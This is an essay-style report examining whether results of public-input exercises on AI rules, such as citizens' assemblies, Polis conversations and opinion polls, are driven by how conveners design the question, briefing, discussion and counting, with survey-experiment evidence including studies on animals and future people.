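# Testing whether public input on AI depends on how the deliberation was designed

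## What the steering objection says and how it can be tested

A public-input exercise on AI is an organised process that collects ordinary people's views in order to set rules for AI systems. The body that commissions and designs it is the convener. Conveners include AI companies and local governments. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank alternative answers to prompts, compared the rankings with its own written rules for model behaviour, and revised some of those rules. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents of the county, in Washington, met over three weekends in spring 2026 and passed 35 recommendations on the county's use of AI.

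Some public input exercises are ordinary surveys. Others run on Polis, an online platform where participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements, and software groups the participants by how they voted. In a citizens' assembly (often called a citizens' jury when it is small), a group picked by lottery hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, these phases of learning, deliberation and decision distinguish assemblies from focus groups and polls.

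The results may feed into an AI constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) outlines two stages of training. The model first learns from answers revised using excerpts of the constitution. Training then rewards or discourages further answers based on the constitution instead of human ratings. Including or omitting a principle can therefore change what the model does for everyone who uses it.

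In an invented example, a developer rewriting its constitution asks the public whether its model should weigh harm to animals when someone requests, say, a dinner menu or the layout of a poultry shed. The subject is realistic because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) already includes "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values its model has to balance.

### Five choices before there is a result

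The developer first has to decide whom to invite. Snohomish County's organisers mailed thousands of letters, chose a demographically representative group from those who replied, and paid each member $500. OpenAI required participants to read English, and acknowledged that its criteria introduced selection bias. Democracy Technologies reported that the organisers of Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI screened out people with no prior knowledge of AI. A screen like that could affect a deliberation about animals. Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?* reports that, in a survey of 1,057 people in 67 countries, 71.7% of AI optimists saw humans as fundamentally superior to animals, compared with 51.8% of pessimists. If people who know about AI also tend to like it, the invented developer's screen would skew the group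 towards people who see humans as superior.

The wording of the question can also steer the answer. "Should the model weigh harm to animals?" invites a yes, since the respondent gives up nothing by agreeing. "Which should the model put first: the user's wishes, the user's budget or harm to animals?" makes the respondent rank harm to animals against other concerns. The same survey on animals asked about legal representation in two reasonable ways and got very different results. When the organisers asked whether an animal should have a right to a representative, such as a lawyer, if AI gave people better insight into its needs, 42.6% said yes. When they offered three approaches to protecting animals, 11.8% picked legal rights and representation, and 63.2% preferred building relationships and communication. These figures don't contradict each other, because the questions differ, but a convener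 who had asked only one question would have reported a different main finding depending on which it was.

The developer must then choose the briefing, which is the written material and expert testimony that a convener supplies before or during deliberation. An animal scientist speaking about pain in poultry would give members a different starting point from a farmer speaking about food prices. A convener also chooses whom to leave out. The Snohomish members heard from professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county employees. The county said it had kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process, but several members wondered why they could not hear from the people they were writing policy for.

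On Polis, the closest equivalent to a briefing is the set of seed statements that the convener enters before participants add their own. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 23 seed statements. If none of the developer's seed statements mentions animals, the subject comes up only if a participant thinks to submit a statement about it and the moderator allows it. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known moderation policy, new statements appeared only after the convener approved them.

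The fourth choice is how people discuss. Assembly organisers draw up seating plans to spread attitudes and demographics across the tables, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes, and facilitators decide when a table has wandered off the subject. A facilitator who thinks the developer's question is about recipes could cut short a conversation about slaughterhouses. On Polis, participants can't reply to each other, and software picks the statement each one sees next. Under the selection rule, which Gelauff worked out from the source code, a statement that everyone has agreed with after ten votes carries 121 times the weight of one that everyone has disagreed with, other things equal. (A bug replaced this rule with a nearly uniform draw between March 2025 and July 2026.) In open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements, so early disagreement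 with a statement about animals could keep it from many of the people who might have supported it.

Last, somebody has to count. Suppose 64% of participants agree that the model should weigh harm to animals. Under majority rule the principle goes in. Under Snohomish County's rule, which required 80%, it stays out. Polis results add another possibility, group-aware consensus, a score found by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group:

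score = (rate in group 1) × (rate in group 2) × … × (rate in the last group)

Suppose the software has found two groups of equal size, and the animal principle has 90% support in one and 38% in the other. Its average support is 64%, and its score is 0.90 × 0.38 = 0.342. A rival principle with 60% support in both groups has a lower average but a higher score, 0.36. If the developer has room for only one more principle, it would add the animal principle if it ranked them by average support, but the rival if it ranked them by score.

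### Four versions of the steering objection

The steering objection is that a public-input result reflects the convener's design choices more than the public's views. Critics may mean different things by this, and at least four versions are worth distinguishing.

The first is concealment, in which the convener influenced the result and hid the influence. In the invented case, the developer's own staff might have picked the animal scientist and told nobody. For *Holding this space*, Parry (2024) interviewed 25 practitioners who design and run assemblies. Several said commissioning authorities had tried to steer the choice of experts or the wording of the final report, and one recalled an authority that threatened to withhold payment until it got its changes. Parry also cites research finding that organisers choose experts and information largely without transparency or meaningful oversight.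 *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of a permanent citizens' assembly in the German-speaking part of Belgium, found considerable room for capture and argued that the lack of media coverage made the problem worse.

The charge of bias is that the design favoured one answer, even if the organisers hid nothing and meant no harm. Pfeffer, in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, argues that agenda-setters hold substantial power because they select the issues and can choose framings that benefit some solutions over others. Webb (2025), in *Citizens' Assemblies*, a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, makes the stronger claim that the flaws appear even when the organisers act with integrity. Where a popular vote followed an assembly, Webb found that voters rejected the assembly's recommendation in 58% of cases, and that the assembly was more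 progressive than the public in 88%, by 25 percentage points on average. Because this evidence compares assemblies with referendums, not one assembly design with another, it cannot show which design choice, if any, produced the gap.

In the authority version of the objection, a critic accepts that the design was open and even-handed but asks who gave the developer the right to choose it. Drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, Beltoft and colleagues argue that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value-laden choices before any participant arrives, and that the authority needed to legitimate a founding process cannot exist before the founding. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore treats the question of which design decisions are open to collective input as part of collective control over AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026),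 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a different convener, calling for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

The most fundamental version of the objection, the emptiness version, is that no public view exists apart from a design, so the design has nothing to distort. Few people have ever considered whether a language model should weigh harm to animals, and on this account the exercise creates the opinion it reports. The idea comes from the social study of science. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) point to research in which publics, issues and models of participation take shape together rather than being "external pregiven categories". Lezaun and Soneryd, in *Consulting citizens*, call consultation methods "technologies of elicitation". A more recent essay, boasblogs' *The futures of deliberative democracy*, applies a similar idea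 to assemblies, arguing that their consensus looks tidy because of agenda setting, clustering, moderation, voting and time pressure.

One version of the objection can be true when another is false. If a developer publishes every page of a lopsided briefing, the bias charge holds but the concealment charge fails. The bias and emptiness versions are also hard to reconcile. To call a briefing on animals biased, a critic needs some idea of what people would have concluded under a fair one, and according to the emptiness version, there is no such conclusion.

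### Three ways to test it

All three tests measure design sensitivity, which is how much a result changes when one defensible design choice replaces another. Both choices must be defensible, because showing that an absurd question can distort a survey's results would prove little about a competent survey.

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly assign survey respondents to different wordings of a question and keep the population, date, other questions and counting method the same. The invented developer might ask half its sample whether the model should "weigh harm to animals" and the other half whether it should "avoid contributing to animal suffering". Because only chance decides who sees which version, a difference between the two halves' answers that is too large for chance to explain must come from the wording. The method is cheap, but it can only test effects that arise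 within a questionnaire.

Multiverse analysis needs no new participants. The analyst runs every defensible combination of data-processing choices on the same answers and reports all the results. Each complete combination is called a specification. If the developer could reasonably use three rules for dropping careless respondents, four numbers of opinion groups, two scoring formulas and two cut-offs, it has 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 specifications, and it can report in how many of them the animal principle survives. Gelauff's study shows that changing a single step can change the result. Polis normally builds each grouping on the previous one as votes arrive. Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, kept the platform's other settings, and got a different number of opinion groups in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff stresses that neither number is the correct one.

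Parallel assemblies are two or more assemblies on the same question, run under the same design or deliberately different ones. To test a briefing, the convener would recruit every assembly in the same way, give each the same question, time, facilitation and voting rule, and change only what the members read and hear. Running several assemblies under an identical design is also useful, because it shows how much results vary when only the participants and their discussions differ. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a British experiment from 2023 with a somewhat similar structure. Members of a representative sample met online in groups for three weekly one-hour sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions, which allowed comparison across groups. The experiment left out expert testimony, so it could not show how changing the briefing would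 affect the results.

### What a test can find

A sensitivity test can have three outcomes. The verdict may change, with the developer adding the animal principle under one briefing but not the other. The verdict may stay the same while the level of support changes, for example from 64% to 75% under majority rule. Or neither may change detectably.

Whether a shift in support changes the verdict depends partly on the decision rule. A move from 64% to 82% only strengthens the verdict under majority rule, but reverses it if the threshold is 80%. Near the threshold, a single vote can change the result. One Snohomish recommendation, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, failed with 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have passed it.

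Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that there is none. With 500 people answering each version of a question and support near 60%, chance alone regularly produces gaps of up to about 6 points, so a real shift of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. For two assemblies of 29, chance gaps can reach about 25 points, even on the generous assumption that members vote independently after spending three weekends talking to each other. If two assemblies agree, the briefing may hardly matter, or the groups may be too small to detect its effect.

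### Those who cannot object

People who dislike an agenda can complain about it. Some Snohomish members felt that the facilitators kept dismissing their concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. They wrote recommendations in their own time and, after some back-and-forth, got them into the final report as an appendix. Hens and people who will be born in 2090 can't do this. If the invented developer's agenda omits them, they will stay omitted unless somebody else notices and cares.

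Procedures that protect dissent don't automatically help. Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution should record lasting disagreements alongside the main text. But a disagreement is recorded only if a participant or the deliberative body proposes recording it, and only if it belongs to a constituency that took part. If animals could disagree with the text, their disagreement would enter the record only if a human raised it.

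Mentioning absent parties creates its own problem, because whoever mentions them also decides what they want. The Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication, was the partner in the survey on animals described above. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the finding as "strong public support for animals having a say in democratic decision-making". In the published results, 77.4% of respondents thought that input from nature should inform environmental laws, while 25.0% chose "including all voices in shared decision-making" when it was one of three options. Nurses or tenants could write in if a summary of their interests was too generous or not generous enough, but animals and future people have to rely on corrections from other humans, who are also guessing.

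## Survey experiments that vary the wording of questions about AI

The best-known split-ballot experiment concerns free speech. In 1940 the American pollster Elmo Roper asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg published the comparison in 1941. According to Frankovic's CBS News article *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% of those asked the first question would "not allow" the speeches, while only 54% of those asked the second would "forbid" them, even though the two answers mean the same thing.

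Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic mentions another possibility, that people without strong opinions won't endorse either verb. They say no to "allow", which counts as opposing the speeches, and no to "forbid", which counts as accepting them. If 21% of the public did this, it would account for the whole gap, with 54% opposing the speeches under either wording, 25% accepting them under either wording, and the remaining 21% giving answers that depended on the verb. On that reading, the emptiness version of the steering objection was true of only about a fifth of the public.

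The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their work, Americans had become more tolerant by then, but the gap remained, with nearly 80% rejecting "forbid" and only about 55% accepting "allow". Schuman and Presser found a similar effect for cigarette advertising on television, but none when they replaced "abortion" with "ending a pregnancy". In a 1989 survey that Frankovic cites, 34% of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic considers double-digit gaps the exception.

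Schuman and Presser also measured how readily people answer questions they know little about. When asked whether local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals, 6.8% of respondents volunteered that they didn't know. When the question offered "not enough information to say" as an answer, 29.0% chose it. Schuman and Presser estimated that about 30% of the public would give an opinion on a proposed law they knew nothing about if the question didn't explicitly allow "don't know". Most people know no more about proposals for governing AI than about local courts, so wording probably affects their answers about AI too.

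### How large a gap a survey can detect

Whether a survey would notice such an effect depends on its size. The standard error is a measure of how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. For a difference between two groups, with shares p₁ and p₂ agreeing and n₁ and n₂ people answering, it is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,000 respondents split into two halves and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the halves is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 6.2 points. But if a wording shifted support by 6.2 points, the result would be significant only half the time, because chance would make the observed difference smaller as often as larger. The usual standard is an 80% chance of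 detecting a shift, which requires a shift of about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points. A survey of this size would almost certainly detect an effect as big as Rugg's, but it would detect a 4-point effect only about one time in four. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 2,450 people per version.

A convener who wants to show that wording doesn't matter has an incentive to run a small survey, because a small survey is less likely to find a significant difference. An equivalence test removes this incentive by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first picks a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then checks whether the data rule out larger differences in both directions. In the standard version, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the wordings equivalent only if the whole interval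 lies within the margin.

Suppose the invented developer asks 1,000 people about its animal principle in two wordings, and support differs by 1 point, with a 90% interval from about −4 to +6. If the margin is 5 points, the result is inconclusive. The sample was too small to show equivalence, because even a difference of zero would have an interval extending slightly more than 5 points on each side. With 4,000 people, the interval would shrink to roughly −2 to +4, and the developer could report equivalence.

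The margin should depend on the decision being made. If support is 64% and the developer uses majority rule, a 10-point shift wouldn't change the outcome, and the survey of 1,000 is large enough to rule out a shift of that size. If the principle needs 60% support to be included, the developer has to rule out a shift of 4 points, which isn't possible with the same data.

### A prompt about the year 2100

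An experiment on American local officials had an inconclusive result. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships, about half of them in 2022 and half in 2023. Everyone answered a question about whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States between now and 2100. Before answering, a randomly chosen group read a prompt that began "Think about children born in your community today" and pointed out that some of them might still be alive in 2100.

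Officials who read the prompt scored 0.120 higher on average on a scale from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive), after adjustment for characteristics such as age and party. The standard error was 0.078 and the p-value was 0.127, meaning that if the prompt had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Hatz and colleagues correctly report that the effect was not statistically significant, but this does not show that reminding officials about future people makes no difference. The 90% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.01 to 0.25. Its upper end exceeds an equivalence margin of 0.2, which equals one official in five moving one step up the scale, so the equivalence test cannot rule out a modest increase in optimism. The results are also compatible with no effect.

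It also measured the officials' forecasts about AI rather than how much they cared about people alive in 2100, since an official could care a great deal about those people and still answer "very negative".

An earlier experiment has the same problem. GovAI's *Appendix C*, a statistical annex to a survey of American attitudes, describes asking people whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed, and concludes that the choice of term did not change responses. That conclusion requires an equivalence test, or at least a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any meaningful difference.

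Averages can also hide effects within subgroups. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. A convener who screened participants for prior knowledge of AI, as the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI did, might end up with a group unusually responsive to that framing.

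### Pausing and regulating AI

In spring 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in the development of some AI systems. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported such a pause; 69% did. The question mentioned only people in favour, so it could be criticised as one-sided.

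YouGov ran a second poll later that month, giving three groups of respondents different versions of the question. Support was 58% when the question gave no background, 61% when it mentioned the letter's supporters, and 60% when it mentioned both supporters and opponents. On this evidence, the complaint was reasonable but the wording made little difference. The version that mentioned only supporters drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. That 8-point drop is larger than any difference between the three versions, and something other than the framing caused it, perhaps the sample or the intervening news.

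Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a more cautious version of the question the same month, telling them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed. Rethink Priorities suggested that the more neutral framing might explain the drop. But 20% of its respondents chose a neutral answer, so the response options or the different sample could also be responsible.

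More recent polls, though not experiments, suggest that the list of options matters. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four choices about the pace of development. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who support a pause may prefer a milder option when a poll offers one, or opinion may have changed in the year between the polls.

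In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The institute, an American polling and research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Given a choice between banning AI systems more powerful than today's and having no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with guardrails, though the wording of the ban stayed the same.

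As with the survey on legal representation for animals, the main finding depends on which question the convener asks. The voters' answers are consistent, because a person can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to doing nothing.

The institute also claims that support for federal oversight holds up more generally across framings. Across eight framings, support ranged from 59% to 78% and always led by at least five to two. This is good evidence that oversight is popular, but weaker evidence about the effect of wording. The 59% was for national-security testing of the most capable models, and the 78% was for mandatory standards over no regulation. These are different policies, so the 19-point range reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The institute says it used split samples for several topics, but does not identify those topics in the report.

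Its sample would have limited any such experiment. Weighting a sample to match the population usually makes estimates less precise, and the institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size. With that margin, a comparison between two halves of the sample could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. It would probably detect a shift like the one on data centres, but a typical difference between two phrasings of the same policy would be too small.

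### Varying the policy instead of the words

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In this kind of experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The packages were proposals for regulating AI, with three features. The aim was either "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" or "strengthening technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, and the rules would apply nationally or internationally. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

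For each feature, Lundgren and Tallberg calculated how often people chose the proposals that had it, averaging over all other features. People chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap slightly understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, the figures imply that people picked safety roughly 60% of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

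The preference for safety was similar in all three areas of application, which suggests that the examples in the question did not drive this answer. Other preferences were less stable. People favoured government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference when the question was about the workplace. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting technology firms write the rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation fell just short of significance (p = 0.072), which does not show that Chinese respondents were indifferent between the two.

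Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment does not test whether its wording steered people's answers, because everyone read the same introductions and feature labels. The researchers took care to balance the wording, opening every set of questions with benefits and risks of comparable length and wording the labels in parallel. But only the safety label mentions harms, and nobody saw a version without the words "against AI harms". The study shows which policies people preferred under one careful description. To learn whether another careful description would have changed the answer, the researchers would have had to randomise the descriptions as well.

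### The Moral Machine and the missing option

One dispute about response options in AI ethics concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through an online game. Each scenario showed a car with two possible outcomes, both fatal to somebody, and players clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. A conjoint analysis estimated the weight of each factor. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's.

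The Moral Machine game did not let players choose to treat two groups of people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the preference for unequal treatment came from this omission. They randomly assigned people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. In one, 1,129 people had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. In the other, 1,223 people could also choose to treat men and women equally.

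When respondents had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the survey's eight questions, all except the one about saving more or fewer people. About 80% chose it even for children and elderly people, despite the very large preference for the young in the original game.

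Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether participants had been offered the option of equal treatment. Because the correct answer differed between the two groups, the exclusions could have made the groups slightly less comparable, but they are very unlikely to account for the 97.9% result.

Adding the third option changed answers far more than any change of wording did in the polls on pausing AI, and it reverses the practical conclusion. A developer who saw only the forced choices might write a rule that cars should favour women, while one who saw the answers with the third option would write a rule that cars should ignore sex, and almost nobody would object. Both sets of answers can be sincere, because people can lean towards one sex when forced to choose and still prefer that cars ignore sex.

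Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that the method of measurement can affect the results, but objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options and not in the third. The same policy sounds kind when described as "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" and monstrous when described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, their third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues calculated that equality answers had dropped by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. The studies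 used different samples, so the new wording may not account for all of the drop.

Their other objection came from unpublished data. After 13 decisions, players could open a page with a slider for each factor and set it to favour one side, the other, or neither. The sliders began at the program's estimate of the player's preferences. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for lawful pedestrians remained strong. For sex, fitness and most of the other weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. Players had favoured high-status people in the game but set the slider to treat everyone alike.

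The preference for humans over animals survived the sliders, but Bigman and Gray's survey left species out, so their randomised test doesn't show whether people would choose to treat humans and animals equally if a question offered that in words. The slider evidence also has weaknesses. The players had volunteered and had just made 13 forced choices, and the sliders' starting positions may have anchored them. Awad and colleagues checked for anchoring by looking only at people who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. An explicit option seems unlikely to overturn such a strong preference, though the drop from 87.7% saving women to almost nobody is a reason for some caution. The animals were also cats and dogs in a car crash, and a preference for saving a pedestrian over a dog is very little evidence of whether an AI model should mention the welfare of hens when someone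 asks it to design a poultry shed.

Awad and colleagues left open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences in different ways or draw out different parts of preferences that are still fragmented and inconsistent. In the first case, the disagreement would be a measurement problem that better questions could solve. The second case is close to the emptiness version of the steering objection.

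### Comparing surveys that were never part of one experiment

Most evidence about wording comes from comparing different organisations' polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the margins differed a good deal. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did, leaving 52% more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of nearly six to one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of less than two to one.

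The surveys differed in too many other ways to establish that the middle answer caused the 25-point gap in positive answers. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 people in March 2026, and Pew surveyed 3,488 members of a standing panel in June. The questions also differed, since being excited about something is not the same as expecting it to do more good than harm.

Differences like these can change results substantially on their own. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials the same question about AI's effects up to 2100 in 2022 and 2023, and the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%. How a pollster finds respondents can matter just as much. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because in one such poll 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

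A split ballot avoids this problem because it changes only the wording. Even a sample that doesn't represent the public can show that a wording affects the people in it, although the effect might be larger or smaller among everyone else.

If negative views of AI lead in five separate polls with different questions, dates and methods, no single one of those choices is likely to have produced the lead. But when polls conflict, the same differences make the disagreement hard to explain. Early in 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", while Rethink Priorities had offered more gradations of good and harm, used a different panel and asked at a different time.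 Any of these differences might have reversed the result. Separating the effects of the description and the answer scale would require randomly dividing one sample into four groups, one for each combination of the two.

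## How question format changes stated concern for animals and future people

In psychology, a person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they think deserve moral consideration. Most people have never had to say where theirs ends, so researchers have to choose a format for the question.

### Marking beings in or striking them out

Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, asked some participants which entities to include in their moral circle and others which to exclude. Across three studies, those asked what to exclude had larger circles.

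Marking the beings that belong in the circle and striking out those that don't are logically the same task, since anything not struck out stays in. A likely reason for the gap is that people are unsure about some beings. Suppose someone given a list of 30 is sure that 12 belong, sure that 8 don't, and unsure about the other 10. Marking gives a circle of 12 and striking out gives a circle of 22, though the person's opinions are the same. Frankovic similarly suggested that when a question uses "forbid" or "allow," people without strong opinions reject whichever action it proposes.

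The effect carried over to later questions. Participants who had been excluding then rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment, and the size of their moral circles statistically accounted for the difference. A convener who opens a questionnaire with such a list may therefore change the answers to the questions that follow.

The hypothetical developer could reasonably ask people either to pick the interests its model should weigh or to delete interests from a list. If doubt explains Laham's result, the choice of format would greatly affect whether people include hens and people who will be born in 2090, but would have little effect for children and neighbours, whom nearly everyone would include either way.

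### Comparing animals to humans, or humans to animals

To say that animals resemble humans seems to be the same as saying that humans resemble animals. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people don't treat such pairs as equivalent. On his theory, someone judging how similar A is to B checks A's features against B's, and features that only A has count for more than features that only B has. People know more about humans than about hens. Suppose a person can think of 6 features that both share, 4 that only hens have and 10 that only humans have, and that the reference point's unmatched features count half. Then the similarity scores are:

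hens compared to humans: 6 − 4 − (0.5 × 10) = −3

humans compared to hens: 6 − 10 − (0.5 × 4) = −6

A hen and a human seem more alike when the hen is compared to the human than the other way round. Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) therefore predicted in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* that likening animals to humans would widen the moral circle, while likening humans to animals would not.

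In the first study, 36 Australian students wrote for ten minutes on how humans and animals are similar, without being told which to compare to the other. They then marked which of 26 animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. Students whose essays likened animals to humans chose 20.4 on average, and those whose essays likened humans to animals chose 14.1. The gap (d = 0.94) was nearly as large as the typical spread among students within a group. But the students picked the direction themselves, and those who already cared about animals may have been more likely to liken animals to humans.

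A second study randomly assigned students to read one of two editorials. Those who read that animals are like humans chose 15.0 animals on average, against 10.1 for those who read that humans are like animals (d = 0.71, p = 0.019). This result depends on Bastian and colleagues' decision to drop two students as outliers. Both had read that humans are like animals and chose more than 23 animals. Including them at 24 animals each, the lowest number they could have chosen, cuts the gap from 4.9 animals to 3.8 and raises the p-value to about 0.07. The editorials also differed in content. One said that animals make choices and understand cause and effect, and the other said that instincts such as hunger and lust drive human behaviour.

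The third study removed that difference and is the best of the three. At a Canadian university, 109 psychology students wrote about what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals or, as a control, what makes telephones similar to computers. The first group then chose an average of 14.6 animals, compared with 10.7 for the second group and 10.9 for the control group. The first group also scored lower on a 20-item measure of speciesism, which covers attitudes to things like farming and animal research. Its average was 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.61 for the second group and 2.54 for the control group.

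Each group had 34 to 40 students, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 animals for the gap between the two animal essays. The participants were mostly young women, and the researchers excluded vegetarians and vegans from the second and third studies, which a convener could hardly do. The later studies repeated the pattern of the first, but the same team ran all three.

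Bastian and colleagues also reported an effect on concern for people. Students who had likened animals to humans rated their willingness to intervene if someone mistreated members of marginalised groups at 82.8 out of 100, against 71.4 for those who had likened humans to animals. The telephone group scored 77.0, and its difference from either of the other groups could easily be due to chance. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024) report a related negative result in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*. Willingness to intervene and dehumanization are different outcomes, so both findings could be right, but the evidence for the effect on concern for people is weaker than the evidence for the effect on concern for animals.

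### Food, feeling and perspective

A question about a dinner menu presents animals as food, while a list of animals may not. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country, varying whether the text classed it as food, whether anyone killed it and whether humans were responsible for its death. Classing the animal as food was enough to lower its perceived capacity to suffer, but killing and human responsibility were not. The invented developer might therefore find less concern for hens by asking about recipes than by asking about animals in general, even if it never mentioned slaughter.

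Mentioning suffering might not correct this. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues found in *Don't mind meat* that reminding meat eaters of the link between meat and animal suffering motivated them to deny that food animals have minds.

Telling people how to think also has mixed effects. In five studies with 3,288 participants, Caviola and Capraro (2020), *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people prioritized humans over animals less when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate, but prioritized dogs over other animals more. An instruction to follow one's feelings could thus raise the priority people give pigs relative to humans but lower it relative to dogs. Reasoning alone on instruction is very different from arguing with other people for three weekends, so these results are weak evidence that deliberation in citizens' assemblies is bad for animals.

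*Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and AI* reports that imagining the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity had no overall effect on moral attitudes, compared with staying objective or receiving neutral instructions. Perspective taking did seem to increase empathy, which went with more favourable attitudes. Once the analysis accounted for such paths, however, staying objective had a positive effect of its own, and the two partly cancelled out. (Some assemblies go further and have members speak for future generations in front of others.)

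### Ratings and budgets

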